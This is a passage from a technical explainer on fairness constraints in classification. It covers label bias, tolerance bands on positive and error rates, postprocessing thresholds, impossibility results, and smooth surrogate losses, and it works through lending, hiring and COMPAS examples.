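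*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, points out that researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had. This is compatible with the curve, which describes the best classifiers for a fixed set of information and labels. Better data can move the whole curve, and a classifier that is not yet on the curve can improve in both respects.

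The more serious challenge is that the labels may be biased, in which case accuracy against them is the wrong measure. Suppose an employer has two groups of applicants of equal size. In each group, half the people have a 0.9 chance of being good at the job and half have a 0.1 chance. But past managers recorded half of the good workers in group 0 as bad. A model fitted to these records gives the stronger half of group 0 a score of 0.45 and the weaker half 0.05. With no constraint, it accepts half of group 1 and nobody from group 0.

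| Constraint | Gap | Error rate on recorded labels | Error rate on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 17.5% | 30% |
| Band of ±0.10 | 0.10 | 19.5% | 14% |
| Strict parity | 0 | 20.0% | 10% |

Measured against the records, strict parity lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, and a band of ±0.10 recovers half a point of that loss. But strict parity actually gives the best possible classifier, and the band adds four points of error. The employer would wrongly conclude from the records that widening the band improved accuracy.

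*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this kind of bias by switching 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative before training. Switching labels harmed fairness much more than leaving members of the group out of the data, and even switching 20 per cent had a sizeable effect.

Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can recover the right classifier from biased records. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) strengthened and extended the proof in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* The proof assumes that, before any bias, the groups have equal base rates and the most accurate classifier accepts the same share of each. Each person's true label differs from that classifier's prediction with probability e, which is below one half.

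The bias affects only group 0. People whose true label is positive stay in the data with probability βp, and the rest of the group with probability βn. The records then turn a share ν of the remaining positive labels into negative ones. If an employer looks for the most accurate classifier on these records that satisfies equal opportunity, it finds the right one exactly when both of these hold:

p1 × (1 − 2e) + p0 × ((1 − e) × βp × (1 − 2ν) − e × βn) > 0

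p1 × (1 − 2e) + p0 × ((1 − e) × βn − e × βp × (1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first term is the same in both conditions and is always positive, so the conditions are easy to meet when group 1 is large and the labels are not too noisy. They hold even if almost all of group 0 is missing, because βp and βn are then close to zero and only the first term is left.

Equal opportunity works because the true positive rate is the same in the biased data as in the population. Good workers in group 0 are missing from the records or mislabeled at random, so those who keep a positive label are a fair sample of all the good workers in that group. The constraint corrects the errors that a classifier learns from the biased labels.

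Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so mislabelling alone can't distort it either. If no one is missing from the data, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for parity reduces to

2 × p0 × (1 − e) × ν < 1 − 2e

In the hiring example, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.80, so strict parity succeeds. If the labels were much noisier, with e = 0.4, it would fail once the records mislabelled more than a third of the good workers in group 0.

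Missing people are a bigger problem for parity, and Blum and Stangl constructed a case where it fails. A change to the hiring example shows how. Suppose the labels are right, but half the good workers in group 0 are missing. Of the group's 200 people, 150 remain, 55 from the stronger half and 95 from the weaker half. The right classifier accepts the 55, or 37 per cent of those who remain, compared with 50 per cent in group 1. It would fail strict parity on these records, but the gap of 13 percentage points is within a band of ±0.15.

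The proofs also extend to more realistic scores, but with weaker guarantees or extra conditions. One version covers any distribution of scores, but guarantees the right answer only for people whose score is far enough from one half. Another covers any class of classifiers, provided that the best one satisfies equal opportunity and stays best under small changes to the scores, and that people with positive and negative labels go missing at similar rates. The guarantee fails in the limit if the same bias acts on the data repeatedly, because group 0's recorded chance of a positive label shrinks towards zero. Sharma and Deshpande themselves call these models of bias simplistic.

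The main difficulty is that the employer can't tell from its records whether the assumptions hold. If the stronger half of group 0 really had a 0.45 chance of being good at the job, and the weaker half 0.05, the employer would have the same data. The recorded labels would then be right, and strict parity would raise the true error rate from 17.5 to 20 per cent. To choose between the two accounts, the employer needs outside evidence, such as how people from group 0 performed when someone else hired them.

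### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Even when everyone trusts the labels, a lender may be able to reduce its gap with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) fix an acceptable loss of accuracy and look for the models with the smallest and largest gaps, whereas the usual approach fixes a band and looks for the most accurate model. Their method suits a lender that knows how much accuracy it can give up but doesn't know what tolerance to set.

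They applied this to COMPAS, the commercial risk score that gave the dataset its name. Their models predicted reoffending from only a defendant's age and number of prior offences. A high prediction is unfavourable here. Among models whose training loss was within 1 per cent of that of COMPAS, the average prediction for black defendants ranged from 0.060 below the average for white defendants to 0.120 above it. For COMPAS it was 0.194 above, a larger gap than in any of the comparable models, some of which had almost none.

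A search among equally good models can remove one kind of gap and still leave another. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the average prediction was at least 0.044 higher for black defendants in every model in the set. The data exclude defendants who stayed in prison, so the comparison doesn't cover everyone COMPAS scored.

The accuracy curve is flat near its top, so models with different gaps can be almost equally accurate. In the uniform-score example, the lowest error rate is 28.75 per cent, at a gap of 0.25. A lender that accepts a relative increase of 1 per cent in the error rate, to 29.04 per cent, can have any gap from 0.13 to 0.37. Accepting four times as much extra error only doubles the width of that range. The trade-off therefore implies that many accurate models will have different gaps, and finding such models does not show that strict parity can be reached without losing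 accuracy.

Such models can arise by chance. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with the same procedure, changing only random elements such as which records went into training. They used three datasets, including Adult and American mortgage applications, and three common kinds of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they trained 5,000 models on a sample of 3,000 records, and repeated this with 45 samples. The gap in positive rates often varied by about 20 per cent between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 per cent.

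Hays and colleagues conclude that choosing the model with the smallest gap would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it could reduce accuracy by about 5 per cent. But a limit of 5 per cent allows a substantial loss, since accuracy varied by only 1.7 points across Zeng and colleagues' results on Adult. The samples were also small. Commercial lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and models trained on that much data would probably differ less.

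A lender has to search for a model with a small gap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from the good ones may be much more discriminatory than the best of them. Hays and colleagues give a rule for when to stop searching. After training each model, the lender calculates an upper limit on how much the next one can be expected to reduce the gap, and stops once that reduction is worth less than the cost of training. In their experiments, the expected improvement fell to hundredths of a per cent per model after about 60 models. The rule covers only retraining by the same procedure, so a different kind of model or better data could still reduce the gap further.

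*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any better alternative exists. An alternative counts as better only if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. This standard is demanding because a model that is more accurate for one group but slightly less accurate for the other does not qualify. The test starts from the assumption that no better alternative exists, so it may miss one when there is little data.

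Missing labels can also make a search misleading. Coston and colleagues studied 7,414 applications for personal loans at an Australian bank, which had repayment data only for the 45 per cent it funded. They simulated outcomes for all the applicants so that they could test models on the unfunded ones too. Their method reduced the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions with about the same performance. But for every method, the difference looked smaller than it was when they tested the models only on funded applicants. A lender that compares models on its own customers may therefore choose one with a larger gap than it thinks.

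## Bands on error rates: equal opportunity and equalised odds

A band can also limit the gap in true positive rates:

l ≤ TPR1 − TPR0 ≤ u

TPR1 is the share of creditworthy applicants in group 1 whom the lender accepts, and TPR0 is the same share in group 0. Equal opportunity is the case l = u = 0. Adding a second band of the same form, on the false positive rates FPR1 and FPR0, gives a relaxed version of equalised odds. Most papers use one tolerance, δ, for both bands, so neither gap may exceed δ.

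The loan classifier satisfies any such band that includes zero, despite its 12-point gap in positive rates. But checking the band requires true labels, which a real lender lacks for the people it refused.

### Thresholds for equal opportunity

The most accurate classifier inside a band on true positive rates again has one threshold for each group:

group 1: accept if the score is above 1/(2 − t/w1)

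group 0: accept if the score is above 1/(2 + t/w0)

Here w1 is the share of all applicants who are creditworthy members of group 1, w0 is the corresponding share for group 0, and t is the threshold shift. Sharma and colleagues give these formulas next to the ones for demographic parity, 1/2 + t/(2p1) and 1/2 − t/(2p0).

The formulas differ because only creditworthy applicants count towards a true positive rate. Accepting someone from group 1 who scores s therefore raises TPR1 by s/(n × w1) on average, and the lender should accept if

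1 − 2s + t × s/w1 < 0, or s > 1/(2 − t/w1)

With positive rates, every acceptance in a group changed the gap by the same amount, so t moved the threshold a fixed distance from 1/2. Here an applicant who scores 0.9 has nine times the effect of one who scores 0.1, so t multiplies the score. The condition can also be written as

s × (1 − t/w1) > 1 − s

The left-hand side is the chance that refusing the applicant is a mistake, multiplied by a weight, and the right-hand side is the chance that accepting them is a mistake. When t is positive, refusing a creditworthy applicant counts as less than one mistake in group 1 and more than one in group 0.

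In the earlier example with uniform scores, the groups are equal in size and their base rates are 0.60 and 0.40, so w1 = 0.30 and w0 = 0.20.

| Largest gap in true positive rates | t | Thresholds | True positive rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.78 and 0.61 | 28.75% |
| 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.54 and 0.45 | 0.74 and 0.69 | 29.03% |
| 0 (equal opportunity) | 0.066 | 0.56 and 0.43 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 29.31% |

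In the last row, turning away a creditworthy applicant counts as 0.78 of a mistake in group 1 and 1.33 mistakes in group 0. Group 0's threshold moves further because group 0 has fewer creditworthy members, so each one has a larger effect on the group's rate. Equal opportunity raises the error rate by 0.56 points, less than half the 1.25 points under strict parity, and leaves a gap of 0.08 in positive rates.

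As with positive rates, a band changes nothing if the unconstrained classifier already satisfies it. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* proves this separately for true positive rates and for false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues state that equal opportunity requires two fixed thresholds and no lottery. This is true if few people share a score, but *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) shows that ties can again make a lottery necessary.

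### Why equalised odds can require a lottery

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because a group's threshold determines both of its error rates. Raising group 1's threshold lowers both TPR1 and FPR1, so the lender can't change one without the other.

The problem is easiest to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives a group one point. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody, to the top right corner, where it accepts everybody. This path is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A lottery between two thresholds can give any point on the straight line between their points. If the lender ignores the scores and accepts people at random, both rates are equal and the point is on the diagonal. The lender can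 therefore reach every point between the diagonal and the curve, once straight lines have bridged any dents in the curve.

Strict equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which has to lie in both regions. Hardt and colleagues show that the best shared point is on whichever curve is lower there. The lender's best possible result then depends on the group it predicts worst, and they see this as an incentive to improve its predictions for that group.

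If the two curves cross, the best shared point may be where they meet, in which case one threshold per group is enough. This happens in the uniform example because the groups' scores are mirror images. With thresholds of 0.567 and 0.433, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.71 and a false positive rate of 0.29. The error rate is 29.31 per cent, almost identical to the rate under equal opportunity.

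Usually one curve is lower than the other over the range that matters. Suppose the lender in the loan table gets better information about group 1. It now accepts 42 of the group's 50 creditworthy applicants and 8 of its other 50 applicants, while its decisions for group 0 stay the same.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 42/50 = 0.84 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 8/50 = 0.16 | 14/70 = 0.20 |

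To match group 0, the lender has to accept fewer creditworthy people from group 1 and more people who are not creditworthy. Moving the threshold can't do this, because it changes both numbers in the same direction. But the lender can reverse each of its decisions about group 1 with probability 1/17. On average it then accepts 42 × 16/17 + 8 × 1/17 = 40 creditworthy people and 8 × 16/17 + 42 × 1/17 = 10 others, which gives rates of 0.80 and 0.20. Its expected mistakes in group 1 rise from 16 to 20, without any benefit to group 0.

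This is a much worse lottery than one among people with tied scores, because it refuses some applicants with very high scores and accepts some with very low ones. It also removes the lender's incentive to predict group 1 well, because any further improvement would break the equality and the lender would have to undo it with more random decisions.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender does not need a lottery. The gaps are 0.04 in true positive rates and −0.04 in false positive rates, so it can use its best threshold for each group. If the gaps exceeded the tolerance, it might still need a lottery, but a smaller one than under strict equality. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example with several groups. Strict equality can hold all groups but one below their own curves. With a tolerance of 0.05, every group in the example is on its curve and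 none needs a lottery.

### Finding the best thresholds for a given tolerance

Cruz and Hardt find the best classifier inside the band with a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the two groups' points on the graph, so there are only four numbers to find. With v1 and v0 for the shares of all applicants who are members of each group and not creditworthy, the programme for two groups is to minimise

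w1 × (1 − TPR1) + v1 × FPR1 + w0 × (1 − TPR0) + v0 × FPR0

subject to

−δ ≤ TPR1 − TPR0 ≤ δ

−δ ≤ FPR1 − FPR0 ≤ δ

and each group's point lying in its own region. The first expression is the error rate, and the lender can give the two kinds of mistake different costs. In a finite dataset there are only finitely many thresholds that make a difference, so each region is a polygon and each of its sides is one linear inequality.

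The solution gives a point for each group. If the point is a corner of the polygon, the lender uses the matching threshold. If it is on an upper side, the lender chooses randomly between two thresholds. If it is inside the polygon, the lender has to add more randomness, as in the example with 1/17.

### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

Cruz and Hardt used the linear programme to test the common belief that more complicated fairness methods improve on postprocessing, which means choosing group thresholds after training. Postprocessing is the simplest way to equalise error rates. Hundreds of papers offer more complicated methods, which change the training data or the training procedure.

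Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes made postprocessing look worse than it is. Researchers usually applied it with strict equality, partly because popular software had no relaxed version, while the other methods satisfied the constraint only approximately. A method that is allowed a larger gap between groups will look more accurate even if it is no better. In the uniform example, the same method has an error rate of 29.31 per cent with strict equal opportunity and 29.03 per cent with a tolerance of 0.05. Researchers also compared methods that started from different models, so one method could outperform another simply because its starting model produced better scores.

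The second problem is harder to fix, since a model trained to be fair has no unconstrained version to compare it with. Cruz and Hardt create one by "unprocessing" the model. They keep its scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gaps.

They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, including income, employment and commuting time, and a sixth dataset on medical spending. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 versions each of 20 algorithms. Four of the algorithms were ordinary (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and the other 16 included a fairness method. The protected attribute in the survey tasks was race, with the four largest groups in the main experiment and the two largest in a second one. In total they trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios, on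 datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records.

In each scenario they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then solved the linear programme for this model at tolerances spaced 0.01 apart. They did all of this on a validation set, then compared the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The thresholds on this one model matched or beat every other model at every tolerance, on every dataset, to within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The tolerances covered a wide range. On the income task with four groups, the most accurate classifier had a gap of 0.38 in one of its error rates.

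Fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. In three of the five survey tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was trained using gradient boosting combined with a fairness method. Those methods had produced better scores, possibly because some of them use far more computation. One took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting. A lender could therefore train with such a method and still do best by setting the final thresholds afterwards.

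Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data about people, not images or text, and could test only methods with usable software. Theory also gives a reason to expect their result when scores are good, since Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that postprocessing a nearly perfect score is nearly optimal. Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where postprocessing does badly, but Cruz and Hardt saw nothing similar in their data. Gradient boosting probably gives nearly perfect scores on large tables, so the result may not carry over to problems where good scores are hard to get. Postprocessing also needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which the law may not allow.

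### Newer tests of postprocessing

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports less favourable results from applying the Fairlearn toolkit's postprocessing for strict equalised odds to 21 combinations of model and dataset. The larger of the two error-rate gaps narrowed in 15 combinations and widened in six. On test data, that gap was at most 0.05 in only seven combinations.

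Much of this comes from choosing the thresholds on the same records used to train the model. Random forests, which account for three of the six failures, fit their training records almost perfectly, so the thresholds worked badly on new people. Some cases were rerun with thresholds chosen on held-out records, but only for demographic parity. For a random forest on data about school students, this reduced the final gap in positive rates from 0.363 to 0.007.

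Very small groups caused another problem. On COMPAS, one model had a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, before any correction, but 0.296 without the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the test data. Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by choosing thresholds on separate data and comparing only large groups. Together the two studies suggest that postprocessing works well for a lender with many records in every group and some of them held back for choosing thresholds.

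*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested methods on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the real people behind them. Postprocessing again reduced the gaps most for a given level of performance, and was more reliable than changing the data or the training. The version for equalised odds was stable, but one that also tries to keep scores calibrated was the most erratic.

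### From equal error rates to the gap in positive rates

A lender with equal error rates may still violate a band on positive rates. One can rewrite the earlier formula for a group's positive rate as

positive rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

Under exact equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting group 0's positive rate from group 1's then leaves

g = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

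In the loan table, this is (0.80 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which falls outside a band of ±0.10 but within one of ±0.15.

When base rates differ between groups, the gap in positive rates under equalised odds grows as the classifier gets better at separating people who would repay from those who wouldn't. If the base rates differ by 0.20, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds stays within ±0.10 only if TPR − FPR is at most 0.5. A lender that has equalised its error rates may therefore move outside a band it used to satisfy when it improves its scores.

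A little slack in the error rates can solve this. If they differ between the groups, the gap becomes

g = (TPR0 − FPR0) × (difference in base rates) + b × (TPR1 − TPR0) + (1 − b) × (FPR1 − FPR0)

where b is group 1's base rate. The last two terms are a weighted average of the error-rate gaps, so a tolerance of δ can move g by up to δ in either direction. Suppose the lender raises group 1's threshold slightly and turns away one creditworthy applicant and one who would default. TPR1 falls to 39/50 = 0.78, FPR1 falls to 9/50 = 0.18, and the positive rate falls to 0.48. The gap is now 0.10. A tolerance of 0.02 on error rates is therefore enough to satisfy both kinds of band, and in this case the number of mistakes doesn't change. Reaching strict parity in the same way, with group 0's decisions unchanged, would take a tolerance of 0.12.

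### Criteria that can't hold exactly together

Under exact equalised odds, the formula gives a gap g of zero, and therefore parity, only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the lender accepts creditworthy people at the same rate as others, so its classifier is useless for telling them apart.

The best-known impossibility result concerns a different criterion, predictive parity. It requires the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy to be the same in each group. In the loan table the shares are 0.80 and 0.63, so the classifier violates predictive parity. Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this is no accident. If V is the share of accepted applicants who are creditworthy, then in every group

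FPR = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − V) / V) × TPR

If two groups have the same V and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier is never wrong. To raise V to 0.80 in group 0 without changing its true positive rate, the lender would have to accept only 6 of the 70 people who would default, instead of 14. Group 0's false positive rate would then be 0.09, compared with 0.20 in group 1. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved an equivalent result for scores at about the same time.

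Defrance and De Bie (2023) recount in *Maximal fairness* that this conflict was at the centre of the public argument about COMPAS. ProPublica criticised the tool because its error rates differed between black and white defendants. The company that made it replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

Defrance and De Bie asked instead which exact criteria can hold together. They examined seven common ones and looked for combinations that leave a real choice of classifiers over a range of base rates. Every pair is possible. For instance, demographic parity and equal opportunity both held in the loan table once the lender accepted 12 more defaulters from group 0. Only five sets of three are possible, and no set of four is.

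### How much slack is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate versions of the criteria can hold at the same time only if base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. This result does not determine how close to equal or perfect they must be when the tolerance is 0.05.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tried to measure the room that a tolerance creates. They start with three quantities: the false positive rate, the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and accuracy. If the base rates differ by D and each quantity may differ between groups by at most δ, the false positive and false negative rates in a group can be at most 2δ/D apart. Among all possible pairs of these two rates, the share that satisfies this is

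4δ/D − 4δ²/D²

for tolerances up to D/2. With base rates of 0.50 and 0.30, as in the loan table, and a tolerance of 0.05, the share is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

This figure makes the problem look easier than it is. It includes classifiers that are wrong nine times out of ten as well as useful ones, and it doesn't account for whether the lender's scores could produce any of them. The loan classifier already has exactly equal values of all three quantities, because its false positive and false negative rates are both 0.20.

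Replacing accuracy with predictive parity gives a harder problem, for which Bell and colleagues found no formula. Instead, they counted the feasible combinations of rates by computer, in steps of 0.01, over all pairs of base rates. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, many combinations were feasible as long as base rates differed by less than 0.20. More combinations were feasible when base rates were close to one half and when more of the accepted people were true positives.

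The loan example shows why better predictions help. Suppose a better classifier accepts 40 creditworthy people and 6 others from group 1, and 25 creditworthy people and 5 others from group 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 25/30 = 0.83 | −0.03 |
| False positive rate | 6/50 = 0.12 | 5/70 = 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Share of accepted who are creditworthy | 40/46 = 0.87 | 25/30 = 0.83 | 0.04 |

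All three differences are within 0.05. This classifier makes 26 mistakes, compared with 40 for the original, but the lender may not have the information to build it.

Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets, with 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. In 29 of the 32, there was at least one size of list for which they could select people and satisfy all three criteria within a small tolerance. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27 per cent for rural students and 9 per cent for urban ones. Another task had a slightly larger difference in base rates, but most of its base rates were between 50 and 70 per cent, and it had solutions for lists of up to 55 per cent of the people.

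The search used the true labels to choose whom to put on each list, but a lender doesn't know the labels when it decides. The search therefore shows that a suitable list exists, but a model might not be able to find it. Jiang and Dobriban make the same objection.

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) sort a trained model's scores into bins and move some people to other bins at random, with probabilities that depend on their group. They use an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, to find the smallest movement that satisfies limits on demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity all at once.

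In one comparison by Hsu and colleagues, the gap for demographic parity fell from 0.021 to 0.011 and the gap for equalised odds from 0.033 to 0.014, with almost no loss in how well the model ranked people. The gap for predictive parity rose from 0.147 to 0.155. In the other comparison, it fell only from 0.109 to 0.099. The first two gaps were small to begin with, partly because they were measured bin by bin and each bin contains only part of a group. Predictive parity, which conflicts most with the other two criteria, hardly improved, so these results are weak evidence that the three can be reconciled.

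Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 experiments are more informative. They use the same regions on the graph as Cruz and Hardt but add predictive parity and set a tolerance of 0.05 on four gaps at once. The table gives results for COMPAS and the census income task, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The middle row for each dataset shows another method, which limits only the gap in positive rates.

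| | Accuracy | Positive rates | True positive rates | False positive rates | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no limits | 68% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, positive rates only | 67% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, all four | 61% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Income, no limits | 79% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Income, positive rates only | 78% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
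| Income, all four | 69% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

On COMPAS, limiting the gap in positive rates lowered accuracy by one point and also brought both error-rate gaps below 0.05. Adding predictive parity reduced it by another six points. On the income data, applying all four limits together lowered accuracy by ten points, but the average gap for predictive parity was still 0.07, which Jiang and Dobriban accept as within sampling error of the target. A better method wouldn't help much, because the best possible result, which they calculated using the true labels of the test data, was at most one point more accurate.

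So a tolerance of 0.05 can make all four criteria feasible, but with a large loss of accuracy. When predictive parity is one of the criteria, these results don't support Bell and colleagues' conclusion that several criteria are much easier to meet without losing accuracy than researchers had believed.

Jiang and Dobriban found it harder still to add a limit on refusals. They tried to equalise the share of refused people whose true label is positive, while also seeking predictive parity and equal true positive rates. There was often no solution at a tolerance of 0.05. There was one at 0.10, but accuracy on the income data fell from 78 to 57 per cent and the gap in positive rates grew from 0.24 to 0.48.

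All of these results assume that people's behaviour is fixed, and therefore that base rates are too. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption. It first equalises error rates with a lottery, as Hardt and colleagues do, and then shows that changing the stakes of the decision can remove the remaining conflict with predictive parity. A lender, for example, might change the terms of the loan as well as the rule for granting it.

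## Training a model to stay inside the band

So far, the lender has trained a model first and set each group's threshold afterwards. It can instead build the band into the training, for example if the law forbids different thresholds for different groups. This is difficult because training usually works by making small changes to the model's parameters, and a small change rarely affects the gap.

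A typical model multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the applicant's margin, and the model accepts everyone whose margin is above zero. Training usually uses gradient descent. The computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the model's loss, a measure of its mistakes, then adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, and repeats.

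If the lender in the loan table changes one weight by a thousandth, every margin moves a little, but probably none crosses zero. The model then still accepts 50 people from group 1 and 38 from group 0, so the gap stays at 0.12. Its slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction for reducing it. When someone's margin does cross zero, the gap jumps by 0.01.

Accuracy has the same problem because it also counts yes-or-no decisions. The standard remedy is to replace it with a smooth loss that grows as a margin moves further to the wrong side of zero. That loss only has to reduce mistakes, while a band has to keep the gap from going too far in either direction.

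Some lenders can skip the constraint. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, show that the largest possible gap comes from accepting exactly the people whose characteristics make them more likely than average to belong to group 1. Accepting everyone else instead gives the largest gap in the other direction. If both gaps are inside the band, every model's gap is too. In their example, 51 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women have high grades, so a college that looks only at grades can't have a gap of more than 0.03 in either direction. Detailed data rarely pass this check. The largest possible gap was 0.967 on the Adult income data and 0.516 on a Dutch census dataset.

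### Smooth stand-ins

The simplest stand-in for the gap uses the margins themselves. It takes the average margin in group 1 and subtracts the average margin in group 0. This changes smoothly with the weights, but it can be far from the real gap. Suppose each group has four applicants:

| | Margins | Average margin | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Group 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

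Zhang, Wu and Wu give an example in which the stand-in for the gap in positive rates is zero but the real gap is 0.25, and another in which the real gap is zero but the stand-in is 0.5. In the second case, a limit on the stand-in would rule out a model that satisfies strict parity.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, point out that this stand-in also doesn't change when the same constant is added to every margin. If the lender adds 2 to every margin in the table, the model accepts three of the four people in group 1 and everyone in group 0. The real gap goes from 0.25 to −0.25, while the stand-in remains zero.

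A curved function can follow the yes-or-no decision more closely, but then the two sides of the band need different curves to keep the problem convex. If the loss and constraints are all convex, gradient methods can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one. A convex function is shaped like a bowl. The points where the bowl is at or below a certain height form one connected stretch, but those at or above it can form two, one on each side. An upper limit on a convex function therefore keeps the problem convex, and a lower limit generally does not. The lower bound needs a concave stand-in, shaped like an upside-down bowl. Only a straight line is both convex and concave and so works for both bounds, which is much of the appeal of using plain margins.

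Zhang, Wu and Wu first rewrite the gap so that nothing in it has a minus sign except a constant:

g = share of group 1 accepted + share of group 0 refused − 1

For the loan table, this is 0.50 + 0.62 − 1 = 0.12. Let m be the margin for someone in group 1 and the negative of the margin for someone in group 0. Each person counts as 1 if m is above zero and as 0 if it is below. One pair of stand-ins for this count is max(m + 1, 0) for the upper bound and min(m, 1) for the lower bound. The first is convex and never below the count, and the second is concave and never above it.

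No model can meet both limits with these stand-ins for any useful band, although one that did would certainly be inside the real band. For every value of m, the first function is at least 1 higher than the second (at m = 0 they are 1 and 0). The averages for each group therefore also differ by at least 1, and adding these differences across the two groups makes the upper stand-in for the gap at least 2 higher than the lower one. The upper stand-in can't be below 0.10 while the lower one is above −0.10.

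Zhang, Wu and Wu therefore derive corrected limits that still guarantee the real band. But Lohaus and colleagues found that often no model can meet these limits either. In their small example, no model met both limits at a tolerance of 1.13, even though a real gap can never exceed 1. Zhang, Wu and Wu still reached smaller gaps than two earlier methods on the Adult and Dutch data by varying the limits. The stand-ins can evidently help a lender adjust the gap, provided the lender checks the real gap afterwards.

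Complex models make the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained models on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset with a limit on the average margins. When the model was complex, changing the tolerance had no effect on the real gap. Such a model can satisfy the limit by giving a few people extreme margins, like the −3 in the table, without changing many decisions.

Extreme margins also occur in simple models. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, found unusually large ones for 7.6 per cent of people in Adult and 5.1 per cent in COMPAS, nearly all of them people with a positive prediction. They recommend a stand-in that always stays between 0 and 1, the S-shaped function

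1/(1 + e^(−w × margin))

where w sets how steep the curve is. With w = 1, an applicant with a margin of 1 counts as 0.73 of an acceptance. With w = 10, the same applicant counts as almost exactly 1, but the slope at that point falls from 0.20 to 0.0005, so training again has almost no gradient to follow. The curve is also neither convex nor concave, so gradient descent may settle on a model that isn't the best one.

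If everyone's value is within γ of the correct 0 or 1, the real gap differs from the stand-in by at most 2γ. Yao and colleagues state that the real gap is at most ε/2 + γ when the stand-in is at most ε, but this can't be right, because the two gaps converge as γ approaches zero. In their tests on Adult, COMPAS and a bank's marketing data, this function gave smaller gaps than the unbounded stand-ins, and its results varied less between runs.

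### Reweighting the records

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) measure the actual gap rather than a proxy for it, then adjust the weight of each training record. The lender needs past records with true labels and groups, and can use any training algorithm that accepts weights. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

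The method uses the two multipliers from the derivation of the best thresholds, λu for the upper bound and λl for the lower. It trains a model, measures the gap, adjusts the multipliers, converts them into weights and trains again. Each multiplier depends on a running total, which starts at zero. After each round the totals change as follows:

θu increases by η × (g − u)

θl increases by η × (l − g)

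Here η is a step size. The multipliers are then

λu = B × e^θu / (1 + e^θu + e^θl)

λl = B × e^θl / (1 + e^θu + e^θl)

where B limits how large they can get. At the start they are equal and cancel out, so the first model is the ordinary unconstrained one.

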